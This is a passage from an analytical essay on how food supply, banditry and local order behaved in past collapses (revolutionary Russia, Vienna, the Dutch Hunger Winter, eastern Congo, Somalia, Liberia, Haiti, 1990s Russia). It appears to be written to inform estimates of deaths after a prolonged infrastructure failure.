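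The evidence for this is moderate at best, because it rests mainly on comparisons of written accounts. No study in this literature has counted assaults through each phase of a famine. Leningrad fits the pattern only partly, because many of the recorded murders for ration cards happened when deaths from hunger were near their peak. One explanation is that some residents were weaker than others. A factory worker on the higher ration might still have had the strength to rob an old woman on the lower one.

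The timing would also vary by place. In Leningrad, the first deaths from starvation came about seven weeks after the siege began, and the worst period came after four or five months. The city had rationing and some stored food. A city with neither could become dangerous within weeks, while one surrounded by farms might take much longer. An estimate that assumes a constant rate of violence is therefore likely to be too high early on, when people are still sharing food, and too low once they start hiding it.

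## Do cities and farmers fight over food?

A city surrounded by farms can still starve if the farmers stop selling food. They may stop without any ill will, because the city no longer makes anything they want.

### Why farmers keep their grain

Suppose a farmer harvests ten tonnes of grain. His family and animals eat four tonnes, and he keeps two as seed. He sells the other four to the city at 100 crowns a tonne and spends the money on coats, which cost 50 crowns each, and on salt, nails and tools.

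Then the factories stop. The few coats left in the shops now cost 500 crowns, so the farmer couldn't buy one even if he sold all four tonnes of grain. If the government doubles the price of grain, he can get 800 crowns, enough for one coat, with 300 crowns left in notes that lose value every week. He does better to store some grain against a bad harvest, fatten an extra pig, distil some spirits and swap the last tonne for boots that city people bring him. The city now gets one tonne from him instead of four, although his harvest hasn't shrunk.

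Hungry workers make even fewer coats, which gives farmers even less reason to sell. Russian officials recognised this deadlock in the summer of 1917, as Lih (1990) recounts in *Bread and Authority in Russia, 1914-1921*. Villagers would not hand over grain without manufactured goods, and factory workers could not make the goods until they had grain.

City people can then barter their belongings, leave for the countryside or take the grain by force. If armed men empty the farmer's barn, he has little reason to grow a surplus for them next year, so he might sow only 60 per cent of his land.

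| Tonnes of grain | Shops full | Shops empty | Year after armed men empty the barn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Family and animals | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Seed | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Stored, distilled or fed to extra pigs | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Available to the city | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

Six tonnes is enough for the farmer's family in a normal year. But if a drought halves the crop, he harvests three tonnes, has nothing stored and goes hungry himself. If he had sown all his land, he would have harvested five tonnes in the drought, and one tonne in storage would have covered the rest of his food and seed.

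### Why Russian cities ran short in 1917

Russia was a major grain exporter before the First World War, and in 1917 it still had a lot of grain. VoxEU's *Russia in the Great War* argues that a one-fifth fall in cereal output would probably not explain the collapse of the grain market. The share of the harvest reaching the market also fell, from 12.4 per cent in 1909–13 to 7.4 per cent in 1915, according to 1914-1918-online's *Food and Nutrition (Russian Empire)*. That would cut market supplies by 40 per cent even if the harvest stayed the same. But the army was taking more grain, so farmers holding back grain can't account for the whole fall.

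In March 1917, just after the fall of the tsar, the Provisional Government declared a grain monopoly. All grain beyond what a household needed now belonged to the state, which would pay a fixed price and supply manufactured goods in return. Very few goods arrived. By Lih's figures, deliveries for civilians fell from 80 per cent of the government's target in May to 15 per cent in early August. At the end of August the government doubled the price. Deliveries rose, but they had started rising before the announcement, so the new harvest may have been the cause.

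Transport was a separate problem. By mid-October, little more than half of the grain that officials had obtained in September had left the collection area. The river shipping season had ended and the railways were in a terrible state. Even before the war, Russia had only a tenth as much railway line per square mile as Germany, according to *The Economic Organization of War Communism 1918–1921* (1985).

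Money lost its usefulness more slowly than in the invented example. In late 1917, delegates from the northern province of Tver went south to exchange goods for grain and found that peasants there still wanted money. Prices then soared. In Viatka province, the price of rye rose by 178 per cent in the first half of 1918, and peasants learned to hold grain instead of banknotes.

Many peasants also thought the army had a better claim to their grain than the cities did. Lih reports that they accepted giving it to soldiers without compensation but expected townspeople to pay. They resented workers who had won an eight-hour day while peasants worked around the clock at harvest time. An appeal to feed the nation therefore worked poorly when peasants suspected the food would go to a city.

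### The bagmen

People who could not get bread by legal means travelled to the grain-growing provinces and brought back what they could carry. Russians called them bagmen or sackmen. One of them, a peasant from Kostroma, north-east of Moscow, told a congress that he had come about 2,100 kilometres because he was hungry, and that "famine is no respecter of paper laws," according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Bagmen*.

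Like him, many bagmen were peasants from provinces that grew too little grain, so the conflict was not simply between cities and farmers. In Riazan province, peasants in the hungry north became angry with those in the south who had enough food but would not share it.

Most bagmen traded, but some fought. One band got about 570 tonnes of grain in a single village and hijacked a train to carry it. Soldiers stopped them in a battle that killed three bagmen. Bagmen also drew grain away from the official system by bidding up prices. In Cheliabinsk, in the Urals, official deliveries fell from about 820 tonnes a day in October 1917 to about 50 to 65 tonnes a day in November. An official blamed crowds of bagmen, but the Bolsheviks had also overthrown the government in the meantime.

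Bagmen were often the only source of food for city people in the first year of the revolution, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Bagmen Flood Moscow (1917)*. The Bolshevik economist Lev Kritsman later estimated that illegal trade supplied about 60 per cent of the bread city people ate in 1918–19. Nobody could count smuggled bread accurately, but even if the true share was half his estimate, the government was trying to suppress a trade that its cities needed.

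The government put armed guards on the railways to confiscate the sacks. An English witness whom Lih quotes saw soldiers at a Petrograd station seizing mostly women, who were least able to defend themselves. Lih thinks people hated these guards more than they hated the secret police. The government also made exceptions. In 1918 it temporarily let workers in Moscow bring home one and a half poods (about 25 kilograms) each.

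### What happened when the state sent armed men

In the spring of 1918 the Bolsheviks sent detachments of armed workers into the villages. They planned to have poor peasants inform on richer neighbours who were hiding grain, in return for a share of it. But the villages mostly united against the detachments, and about a fifth of the workers died between May and December. The state and the party suffered more than 10,000 casualties in the conflict from July to September alone.

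From late 1918, under a new system called the *razverstka*, officials gave each village a quota and promised to leave it alone once it had delivered the grain. If it did not, they could jail the members of the village council. Lih finds few significant uprisings in the countryside under firm Bolshevik control between the summers of 1918 and 1920. The state's grain collections roughly doubled, from about 1.8 million tonnes in 1918–19 to 3.5 million the next year, though it also controlled more territory by then.

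Lih regards the quotas as a rough compromise with the peasants. The historian Orlando Figes, in *A People's Tragedy* (1996), gives much more weight to how brutal the collections were and how much the collectors took. Good evidence supports both views. A village can resist a predictable demand less fiercely than a raid and still lose grain it needs for food and seed.

Meanwhile, Moscow lost roughly half of its about two million people between the middle of 1917 and the end of the civil war, according to *Urbanization and Deurbanization*. Petrograd's population fell from about 2.3 million to about 720,000 in 1920. Hunger and disease killed many residents, but most of the decline came from people leaving. Many workers still had relatives in a village, and some could claim a share of its land.

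The largest of the later revolts began in Tambov province, south-east of Moscow, in August 1920. The harvest was poor, and Figes calculates that handing over the full quota would have left peasants with about a tenth of the grain they normally needed for food, seed and fodder. They attacked the collectors, and a former police chief named Alexander Antonov built an army of tens of thousands. The government sent about 100,000 troops, took families hostage and authorised poison gas. Figes cites an estimate that the government shot 15,000 people and imprisoned or deported 100,000.

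In the spring of 1921 the government replaced the quotas with a tax and made private trade in grain legal again. By then a severe drought had begun in the Volga region, where peasants had sown less land and had few reserves. About five million people died in the famine of 1921–22, even though the American Relief Administration was feeding some ten million a day at its peak. A drought in much the same region had led to a famine in 1891–92 that killed about 400,000. Seven years of war, disease and broken railways explain part of the difference, so requisitioning did not cause all of it. But if requisitioning caused even a tenth of the deaths in 1921–22, it killed about 500,000 people, far more than the army shot in Tambov.

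### Raids on the fields around Vienna

Vienna also had a government that rationed food and fixed its price. According to *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg monarchy's last years, Galicia grew a quarter of the Austrian half of the empire's grain in peacetime, but was lost when it became a battlefield. Price limits then gave farmers less reason to grow more (1914-1918-online's *Food and Nutrition (Austria-Hungary)* describes this effect for cereals). The city's first food riots broke out on 11 May 1916.

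Healy's *Vienna and the Fall of the Habsburg Empire* describes Vienna's residents as waging a "socially devastating war against one another" in shops, streets and apartment buildings. They faced near starvation by 1917. In June 1918 the authorities halved the weekly bread ration to 630 grams, and crowds that contemporaries put at about 30,000 people went out to the villages north of the city. Some offered to buy potatoes. Others threatened farmers or dug up the unripe crop themselves, wasting much of it.

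In Germany, too, city people filled the trains to the countryside after the hungry winter of 1916–17, and police searched their bags on the way home. Theft from fields became common near large cities, and farmers organised guards. The thefts continued after the armistice in November 1918 because the Allies kept up their blockade into 1919 and food remained scarce. They led to far fewer killings than the fighting over grain in Russia.

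### The Dutch hunger journeys

In September 1944 the Dutch government in exile called a railway strike to help the Allied advance. The German occupiers retaliated by banning food shipments to the cities of the western Netherlands. They relaxed the ban in November, but there was little fuel for transport and the canals soon froze. From December to April, official rations in the big cities provided roughly 400 to 800 kilocalories a day. About 20,000 people died.

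Hundreds of thousands of people went to the farms on foot or by bicycle, often with prams or handcarts. Some stayed close to home, and others travelled more than 100 kilometres to the north and east. They exchanged sheets, watches and jewellery for potatoes and grain. Some farmers demanded a lot in return, while others gave away meals and let strangers sleep in the barn. On the way home, guards at bridges and checkpoints sometimes confiscated the food.

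Ingrid de Zwarte argues in *The Hunger Winter* (2020) that local committees and churches were important to survival. They ran kitchens for children and helped send about 40,000 children to families in places with more food. Theft rose and people stripped empty houses for firewood, but there was no war between the cities and the farms.

### Why the Dutch mostly bartered

Trust in money explains little of the difference, because many Dutch farmers also preferred linen to banknotes. Barter worked in the Netherlands because city households still had linen to trade. The famine there lasted one winter, and a family that had to trade every month for three years, as in Russia, would have run out.

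Distance mattered more, since a healthy Dutch adult could reach a farm and return within days, while a bagman might need a train and several weeks. But crowds raided the fields around Vienna, which were even closer, so short distances don't guarantee peaceful trade. The season may have mattered too. In June the potatoes around Vienna were in open fields that nobody could guard properly, while in winter the Dutch potatoes were in barns and cellars, where visitors had to deal with the owner.

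The Dutch also had good reason to expect relief. Allied troops held the south of the country, Swedish food arrived early in 1945, and Allied aircraft dropped supplies from the end of April. Expecting the courts to reopen soon gave visitors from the cities more reason to behave well and farmers less reason to fear them. Russians in 1918, by contrast, did not know who would govern them the following year.

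Armed requisition probably did the most to raise the death toll in Russia, because it brought retaliation and reduced the next harvest. The German occupiers of the Netherlands took food too, but Dutch city people had few guns and shared an enemy with the farmers. The Netherlands was also richer than Russia and had not just been through a revolution, and we can't separate these causes with so few cases.

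### Would modern farmers behave the same way?

More than four-fifths of Russians lived in the countryside in 1917, whereas fewer than two per cent of workers in the United States farm today. A modern grain farm of 400 hectares might harvest 2,800 tonnes of wheat, enough to feed about 13,000 people for a year at 2,000 kilocalories a day each. The farmer's family could eat less than one tonne of it, and they would have far too few pigs to eat the rest. So they would have less reason than a Russian peasant had to keep the crop from hungry people.

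Payment could still fail much faster than it did in Russia. Most people now pay electronically, which became impossible in Maracaibo when the power failed. The farmer in the invented example lost interest in money over months, but after a modern infrastructure failure his customers might already be unable to pay him on the first day.

A modern farmer also needs different goods. A Russian peasant could plough with his own horse and go without a new coat, but a modern farmer needs tens of thousands of litres of diesel to work 400 hectares, and city people can't bring him that much on foot. If he can't get it, the grain already in his silos may be the last large crop for some time, so he may hold on to it. At the yield of 1.3 tonnes per hectare that Denkenberger and colleagues cite for farming without industry, the same land would feed only about 2,400 people, and only if enough people came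 to work it.

A modern farmer's grain would also be harder to hide or defend. Russian collectors had to search millions of barns, but a few large silos may hold a modern district's entire harvest. A government could find and ration that grain much more easily than the Bolsheviks did, but an armed gang could also find it more easily. City people would have fewer relatives on farms to take them in, so leaving the city would help them less than it helped the workers of Petrograd.

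City people could offer farmers labour, which farmers now seldom need. A combine harvester can cut 30 hectares in a day, while a person with a scythe might cut half a hectare. Without diesel, a farmer would need about 60 people to replace one machine, and more to bind and thresh the grain. City people could work in exchange for food, or grow their own food, as many Russians did on garden plots in the 1990s. But few of them know how to use a scythe, few farms have one, and the two sides would have to agree on terms before the workers became too weak to harvest.

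## When do armed groups take control?

An armed group that seizes a district's grain silos can empty them and leave, or it can stay and live off the next harvest. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of government on that choice in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993).

### Why a bandit might settle down

Olson's roving bandits take whatever they find and move on. People then plant less, as Russian peasants did under requisitioning, so after a while there is little left to steal. A stationary bandit holds a territory, keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share of what people produce. People keep the rest, so they have a reason to go on producing. The bandit also gains by forbidding murder, which would leave fewer people to tax, and by repairing a road if that brings in more trade.

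Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but used his army to suppress bandits. Most people under Feng apparently much preferred him to roving bandits.

Olson doubted that a large population could establish order by agreement. In a band of 50 or 100 people, each family gets a noticeable share of the benefits of peace and can see whether the others are doing their part. Someone who works for peace in a city of a million bears the full burden of his own effort but gets only about a millionth of the benefit. Olson concluded that order in large societies normally comes from whoever can organise the most force.

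Whether a gang loots a village once or taxes it every year depends on how long the gang expects to stay in control. Suppose it can take all 100 tonnes of the village's grain and ruin the village, or take 30 tonnes every year and leave the villagers enough to eat and plant. If the gang has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the village from each year to the next, taxing brings 30 tonnes in the first year, an average of 27 in the second and so on, for an expected total of 300. If the chance is 50 per cent, the expected total is only 60, so the gang gets more by taking everything now. The expected total is 30/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance of keeping the village for another year, so taxing brings in more than looting only when *q* is above 70 per cent.

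After an infrastructure failure, most of the food worth stealing would at first be in shops, warehouses and silos, and nobody would be replacing it. A gang would have no harvest to protect for months, and might starve before one came in. If Olson is right, we should expect plunder until crops are growing, and taxation only after that.

His theory also implies that a settled bandit has a reason to keep farmers and mechanics alive, but not people who produce nothing, such as pensioners in a block of flats. The economist Tyler Cowen questions more broadly whether settled rulers behave like profit-maximising businesses. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), he gives the examples of Stalin and Mao, who both held power securely while millions of their taxpayers starved.

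### Tests in eastern Congo

Armed groups have run much of the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo since the 1990s. *On the Origins of the State* (Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) uses two sudden price rises to study when these groups settle in one place. Surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages, working with local elders and others to reconstruct the history of the villages and 411 nearby mines year by year since 1995.

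The first price rise was in coltan, an ore used in electronics. Buyers rushed for it in 2000 after Sony announced the PlayStation 2, and the price went from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Coltan is easy to tax because a miner may dig 20 kilograms a day, and porters have to carry it out in sacks. Gold, which became much more expensive after 2006, is hard to tax because a day's work yields a few grams that a miner can hide or swallow.

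When the price of coltan rose, armed groups settled at the mines, taxed the loads leaving them and guarded the miners. When the price of gold rose, they settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent the income from gold. They sold work permits, and later taxed each person and market stall. Officials collected the taxes and courts settled disputes. One group, the NDC-R, had 2,377 members and controlled 108 villages by 2017. It carried out censuses, punished theft and had its own anthem.

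These results fit Olson's idea that bandits settle where they can collect a steady income. But groups also fought over the best places. The share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points in gold areas. Even if people are better off once a bandit has settled, some may die while he drives out his rivals.

Whether villagers benefited depended on which armed group controlled the village. Under militias with Congolese roots or members of the national army, households acquired more cattle, and villages had more weddings and newcomers. Sánchez de la Sierra found no such benefit under groups tied to foreign interests, which carried out 60 per cent of the 931 attacks on villages in the survey. People died in 61 per cent of these groups' attacks. Armed groups may choose villages that are already getting richer, so he also compared places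 before and after a 2003 peace agreement that made some groups leave. The exact figures are still uncertain because they rely on people's memories of events ten or more years earlier.

*On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) tested whether bandits plunder more when they expect to lose their territory. It studied the FDLR, a notoriously brutal group that grew out of the forces behind the Rwandan genocide. By 2009 the FDLR was taxing villages in Basile, a Congolese chiefdom, and rarely attacking them. Each year it collected about $500 per village through a tax on each person and about $83 through pillage.

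In 2009 some 30,000 Congolese and UN troops drove the FDLR out of most of these villages. The FDLR regrouped in a nearby forest and came back to rob the villages, which the army was too weak to protect. Pillaging rose by 350 per cent in the villages the group had taxed and did not change elsewhere. One former fighter said that those who pillage do so "because they know they cannot stay".

This is good evidence for Olson's point about time, although only 18 of the villages were in the FDLR's territory. It also suggests that a weak government can make things worse by driving out a settled group without replacing its protection. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues report in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* that where the state negotiated with rebels instead, plunder did not increase, but new rebel groups appeared.

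Life under the FDLR was not especially safe either. Residents of only 22 per cent of its villages thought that somebody was protecting them effectively, compared with 38 per cent elsewhere. All of these groups could also earn money from a world market that was still working. After a wide infrastructure failure, nobody would be buying coltan, and food would probably be the income most worth fighting over.

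### Somalia's looted farms

Somalia is probably the best-known case of a country without a government. President Siad Barre, who took power in 1969, relied on foreign aid to pay for an army and civil service much larger than the country could afford. Civil war broke out in 1988, and donors suspended much of the aid in 1988–89 because of human rights abuses (Menkhaus 2018, *Elite Bargains and Political Deals Project*). Clan militias drove Barre out of the capital, Mogadishu, in January 1991 and then fought each other. They had plenty of weapons because first the Soviet Union and then the United States had armed Barre's forces. According to ACCORD's *Understanding Civil Militia Groups in Somalia*, clans also armed themselves because they expected rival clans to attack.

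Barre's soldiers retreated to the farmland between the Jubba and Shebelle rivers. They had no supplies, so they emptied the grain stores. They also destroyed pumps and tools, and farming there nearly stopped. A severe drought made food scarcer, and in November 1991 fighting closed the main ports. *Somalia's 20-Year Experiment in Hybrid Governance* (Menkhaus, 2012) puts the deaths from the famine at 240,000.

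Red Cross surveys found that herders and townspeople were eating almost normally, while farmers along the rivers and people who had fled the fighting were starving. Farmers can't move a full grain store out of an army's reach the way herders can move their camels. In a modern infrastructure failure, farming districts could also be among the most dangerous places if armed groups reached them before guards did.

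Looters also targeted food aid. Many were young militiamen whose commanders had stopped paying them and whose clan elders could not control them. Militiamen took part of the first UN food shipments before the 500 UN soldiers meant to guard the food had arrived, according to Down To Earth's *Hunger in a bitter battle of bullets and bullies*. UN experts thought 500 guards could secure Mogadishu's docks, but the UN's envoy, Mohamed Sahnoun, came to believe the job might need several thousand (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Relief agencies hired local gunmen to protect their convoys, so some relief money went to the same kind of people who were stealing the aid.

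Estimates of how much of the aid went missing differ widely. The Red Cross, which distributed about three-quarters of it, reported losses of 10 to 15 per cent. Sahnoun's mission thought thieves were taking about 20 per cent on the roads to the famine areas in November 1992. His successor, Ismat Kittani, said 80 per cent. Imtiaz Shaheen, the Pakistani general who commanded the first UN troops, said people had invented that figure to justify a larger military operation.

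Thieves may have taken as little as 15 per cent of the food or as much as 80 per cent. I find the lower estimates more convincing, because the Red Cross was counting its own deliveries and Kittani's figure supported a decision to send troops. But the Red Cross had a reason to play down its losses. We also can't work out the number of deaths directly from any of these estimates, because most of the stolen food was still eaten, either by the people who took it or by people who bought it.

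Somalis also helped one another. In the first year, village committees, often based at mosques, provided most of the relief, but starvation eventually overwhelmed them in the worst-hit region. Armed men had largely caused the famine, yet some food still travelled without guards. In December 1992 Rony Brauman, the president of Doctors Without Borders, saw Somali convoys leave Mogadishu with 400 tonnes of food and no armed protection. About 20 kilometres away, journalists were crowding around a heavily armed American convoy that carried 20 tonnes.

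### How order returned to parts of Somalia

According to Menkhaus, people in many Somali towns and neighbourhoods had set up some kind of local order by 1995. Clan elders settled disputes under customary law, clerics set up Islamic courts, and market women shamed militiamen into behaving better. Businessmen paid for courts and police because robbery was bad for trade. Many young gunmen were happy to join a local police force, which paid a salary and was safer and more respectable than running a roadblock.

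This partly contradicts Olson, since whole towns established some order by agreement. But the agreements usually depended on people with guns, and some militia leaders began calling themselves governors. *Governance without Government in Somalia* (Menkhaus, 2007) describes a shift "from warlord to landlord", in which men who had acquired property wanted more security. The cost of security also affected who later gained power. *The Security Bazaar* (Ahmad, 2017) uses a survey of Somali businesspeople to argue that this cost was a major reason they came to support Islamist rule.

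Private companies in Mogadishu ran electricity grids and piped water to paying customers. In some towns, elders decided what a generator owner could fairly charge. People can therefore restore some infrastructure on a small scale without a national government. But the Somali companies could import generators and fuel, and their customers received money from relatives abroad. A global failure would cut off both the imports and the money.

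Local order did not steadily grow into a national state. Menkhaus argues that many powerful businessmen wanted enough security to trade, but not a government strong enough to tax and regulate them. After 2006, foreign occupation and the rise of the jihadist group al-Shabaab damaged many of the local arrangements. Al-Shabaab punished thieves by amputation and restricted foreign food aid during the 2011 famine. African Arguments' *What Al-Shabaab Understands About Somali Authority* points out that nobody reported starvation deaths in al-Shabaab's territory during the 2017 drought, when the group distributed aid through its own system. The lack of reports may be partly because few outsiders could enter the territory.

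Somaliland, in the north-west, did better than the south. Government forces had destroyed most of its main city, Hargeisa, in 1988, and Somaliland declared independence in 1991 with little money and many armed men. Militias fought over the port of Berbera in 1992, and more fighting followed in the mid-1990s. But long conferences of clan elders produced a government that most clans accepted, and Somaliland now has courts, police and a parliament with a house of elders. An essay from the Social Science Research Council also credits merchants who gained control of the new state. Hargeisa was damaged as badly as almost anywhere in the country, so physical damage alone can't explain why the south remained violent for so much longer.

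In *Better Off Stateless* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson compared 18 measures of Somalia's welfare, including life expectancy and infant mortality, before 1991 and in the early 2000s. He found that nearly all had improved without a government. This is plausible partly because Barre's state was so bad. In *Governance Without Government in the Somali Territories* (2019), Stremlau describes it as predatory and discusses the argument that having no state may be preferable to it.

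But Leeson's starting period includes the first years of the civil war, which sets a low baseline. His national figures also include Somaliland, which had a government, and medicine and telephones were improving almost everywhere over the same period. Most importantly for an estimate of deaths, his comparison leaves out the famine of 1991–92. People alive in 2005 may well have been better off than under Barre, but that doesn't show how many died in between.

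### Liberia, 1989–2003

On 24 December 1989 Charles Taylor's rebels invaded Liberia from Côte d'Ivoire with perhaps one or two hundred men. Libya had trained many of them, and the leaders of Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire supported them. President Samuel Doe had taken power in a military coup and filled the army with members of his own ethnic group. His soldiers responded to the invasion by killing civilians in Nimba County, which drove many young men there to join Taylor. By mid-1990 rebels were in the capital, Monrovia, and in September a rival rebel group killed Doe.

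West African peacekeepers stopped Taylor from taking Monrovia, but he soon ruled most of the rest of the country. He sold timber, rubber, iron ore and diamonds to foreign buyers and ran an administration from the inland town of Gbarnga. In this respect he resembled Olson's stationary bandit. But many of his fighters received little or no pay and lived by robbing villagers and travellers. An armed group can therefore act as a government in its dealings with foreign companies while its fighters rob local people.

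Sending soldiers to protect supplies helps only if somebody feeds, pays and disciplines the soldiers. In Liberia, the peacekeeping force, ECOMOG, also looted, and Liberians joked that its name stood for "Every Car or Moving Object Gone". When fighting returned to Monrovia in April 1996, militiamen stole hundreds of vehicles from relief agencies, and many agencies then cut back their work.

The historian Stephen Ellis argues in *The Mask of Anarchy* (1999) that loot doesn't fully explain the violence in Liberia's civil war. Fighters wore wigs and masks, and some ate parts of their victims, because they believed this gave them spiritual power. Elders in secret societies had once controlled who could use such rituals, and the war weakened that control. If Ellis is right, a calculation of what armed men gain by plunder will leave out some of their reasons for killing, and the violence in another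 country could take a different form.

Taylor won an election in 1997 with about 75 per cent of the vote, partly because many people thought he would go back to war if he lost. He did not govern carefully as president. A new rebel group attacked from Guinea, and another followed from Côte d'Ivoire. The UN banned trade in Liberian diamonds in 2001 and timber in 2003. Taylor left in August 2003 as rebels shelled the capital, and the UN then authorised a force of up to 15,000 peacekeepers.

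Liberia's largest power plant, the Mount Coffee hydroelectric dam, failed because of the war. The operators had to leave when the fighting reached it in 1990, the water rose over the dam and broke through it, and looters later stripped the machinery. Monrovia had no public electricity until 2006, when the government switched on lights in a few streets. Warlords did not return in the almost three years after Taylor left, when the city had peacekeepers but no grid.

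### Haiti's gangs

Haitian politicians and businessmen had paid armed groups in poor districts for decades to deliver votes or break up protests. The country disbanded its army in 1995, leaving many former soldiers without work, and its police force was small and badly paid. The gangs became more independent as they earned more from kidnapping and extortion. After gunmen assassinated President Jovenel Moïse in July 2021, the gangs expanded across the capital, Port-au-Prince. Many of their guns were smuggled in from the United States.

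Gangs in Port-au-Prince gain much of their power from their location, which lets them charge lorries and buses to use the main roads out of the city and take money from importers who use the ports. In September 2022 an alliance led by Jimmy Chérizier, a former police officer, blocked the Varreux terminal, which stored most of the country's fuel. Hospitals ran short of diesel for their generators and water companies cut deliveries. In October cholera killed people in Haiti for the first time in more than three years, and the shortage of clean water and fuel made the outbreak harder to control. The police reopened the terminal in November, after nearly two months. A few hundred armed men can apparently cause many of the effects of an infrastructure failure by holding a single site.

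In early 2024 rival gangs in Haiti joined forces, freed thousands of prisoners and attacked the airport, which closed for almost three months. The prime minister, Ariel Henry, was abroad at the time and resigned without returning.

Residents also killed suspected gang members. On 24 April 2023 a crowd in Port-au-Prince took about a dozen suspects from the police, beat them and burned them. Similar killings spread under the name *Bwa Kale*, and by early July the UN's office in Haiti had counted at least 264 deaths. The movement frightened the gangs enough that kidnappings fell sharply for a while. But crowds had no reliable way to tell a gang member from a stranger, and gangs took revenge on neighbourhoods that resisted them.

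The UN counted more than 5,600 killings in 2024, or nearly 50 per 100,000 people. In the second quarter of 2025 it attributed over 60 per cent of the dead and injured to security force operations against gangs, about a quarter to the gangs and about an eighth to self-defence groups. Predation can therefore kill many people who fight the predators, as well as those they rob. By late 2025 about 1.4 million people, more than a tenth of the population, had fled their homes.

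Several things have kept the gangs from taking the whole country. Police and residents have barricaded some districts, and a Kenyan-led force arrived in June 2024, though it never reached its planned size. In September 2025 the UN Security Council authorised a larger one. The gangs also depend on the businesses they rob, because they can't collect tolls on a road if lorry drivers are too afraid to use it.

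### Did infrastructure failure create the warlords?

In all three countries, armed groups were active before the infrastructure failed. Somalia had been at war for more than two years when its government fell, and soldiers then wrecked the pumps and grain stores. In Liberia, Taylor's invasion led to the loss of the dam at Mount Coffee. Haiti's electricity had been unreliable for decades, but the fuel crisis of 2022 began when a gang blocked the terminal. These cases show that armed groups can destroy infrastructure and cause famine, but not that a blackout alone leads ordinary residents to form militias.

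| Shared condition | Somalia, 1991 | Liberia, 1990 | Haiti, 2021 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing armed groups | Clan militias and Barre's army | Taylor's rebels and Doe's army | Gangs that politicians and businessmen had paid |
| Goods they could seize | Grain, livestock and food aid | Timber, rubber, iron ore and diamonds | Tolls, ransoms, fuel and imports |
| Armed men without regular pay | Former soldiers and militiamen | Fighters who lived by looting | Former soldiers, and police on low pay |
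| Little prospect that the state would soon regain control | Rival militias held the capital | The president was dead and rebels held most of the country | The government survived but could not retake much of the capital |

I chose these cases because armed groups took control, so they can't be used to estimate how often the same conditions lead to a better outcome. They did in Somaliland, which had armed groups, unpaid fighters, a valuable port and no national government to wait for. Its elders and merchants still managed to stop most of the fighting.

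Expecting the state to return can also deter some people from stealing and lead others to steal more. In the Dutch famine, it probably discouraged people from robbing farmers, but the FDLR's men plundered more once soldiers made it impossible for them to stay. A radio message that the government will be back in a month might calm a town but prompt the gang outside it to take everything it can before then.

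A long infrastructure failure could create some of these conditions where they do not exist today. If banks stopped working, governments would struggle to pay soldiers and police, and soldiers with hungry children might follow any commander who could feed them. Prison guards might stop coming to work. Silos, fuel depots and warehouses would become the most valuable places in the region. If people heard nothing from their government for weeks, they might reasonably conclude that it no longer existed.

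Armies and police forces could also prevent much of this, because they already have the weapons, vehicles and chain of command that a new gang would need to acquire. They would first have to feed their own people. A government that stored food for its soldiers and their families would have a better chance of keeping the soldiers loyal, and could then use them to guard the silos. If the stored food ran out, the same units would take food by force, and they would be better equipped to do so than any other group in the country.

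How quickly an armed group could take control also depends on whether a place already has gangs and guns. Gangs that already charge lorries to pass through a city could control it within days of the police going home. In a town with few guns and no organised crime, a new group would need time to find weapons, recruits and a leader. An estimate of deaths across many countries should therefore not apply Mogadishu's experience to all of them.

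## How do households survive when the economy collapses but the state remains?

Russia in the 1990s, Armenia in 1992–95, Argentina in 2001–02 and Cuba since 2024 lost much of their income or electricity. Unlike Somalia and Liberia, they kept governments that could still police the streets and hand out some food or money. Most people in these four countries coped without robbing each other. This seems to be good evidence for the cooperation assumption, but it is weaker if people relied on supplies that a wider collapse would also cut off, rather than on what they arranged among themselves.

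### Unpaid wages and potato plots in Russia

Between 1990 and the end of 1998, the average money income of Russian households fell by two-thirds. *The Myth of the Urban Peasant* (Clarke, Varshavskaya and colleagues, 2000) cites survey data indicating that only a quarter of employed people were being paid in full and on time. Many kept going to work anyway. A job still gave them a claim to the back pay, and some employers rented fields where staff could grow potatoes and provided buses to get there.

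City families in Russia grew only about 8 per cent of their own food by value in 1998, and those in Moscow and St Petersburg grew almost none. Journalists described city families living off their garden plots, and official figures seemed to support them because household plots produced well over half of Russia's food by value. But that total included food from villagers who raised animals using the land and fodder of collective farms.

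The share of calories was probably higher, because potatoes are cheap per calorie. But even if it was three times as high, a city whose deliveries had stopped would still lack about three-quarters of its food. Most gardeners also had to travel to their plots. In Lyubertsy, near Moscow, the return journey took almost four hours on average, so many people could not have reached their potatoes without trains or petrol.

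Clarke and colleagues also surveyed households in four cities and found that the poorest were the least likely to grow their own potatoes and vegetables. Families with a car or motorcycle were about twice as likely to grow them as families without one. The average gardening household put in 860 hours a year and still spent as much money on food as other households. The researchers concluded that gardening was mainly a leisure activity for people who were already fairly secure.

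Southworth (2006), in *The Dacha debate*, disagrees. Using a survey that followed the same urban households between 1994 and 2003, he found that they turned to gardening after their economic troubles began, and he estimated that the gardens were profitable. His method is better for finding out why people garden, because a single survey can't show whether a family started gardening after its wages stopped. Both accounts could be true if families with a car took up gardening when they lost income, while poorer families had no way to reach a plot. For an estimate of deaths, it matters more that the people closest to hunger got the least from gardens.

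More than 60 per cent of Russian gardening households gave some of their produce to friends or relatives, and those that did gave away 30 per cent of it on average. But the most reliable source of money was the state pension, so an unpaid worker with a grandmother at home was often better off than one without. *The Russian dacha and the myth of the urban peasant* (2002) concludes that most households adapted simply by spending less.

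### Favours, barter and protection

Russians were long used to getting things without paying full price. In *Russia's Economy of Favours* (1998), the sociologist Alena Ledeneva describes *blat*, the use of personal contacts to obtain scarce goods and services. In Soviet times most people had some money but the shops were often empty, so a friend in a butcher's shop or a hospital was very useful. Nobody repaid a favour immediately, and friends did not like to call it an exchange.

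In the 1990s the shops filled up and money became scarce. A friend in a butcher's shop became much less useful, and people used their contacts to find jobs, loans and official permits instead. People can therefore keep exchanging favours after a currency collapses, but this helps only those who know somebody with something to offer. Strangers get nothing this way, and pensioners get little if all their friends are pensioners too.

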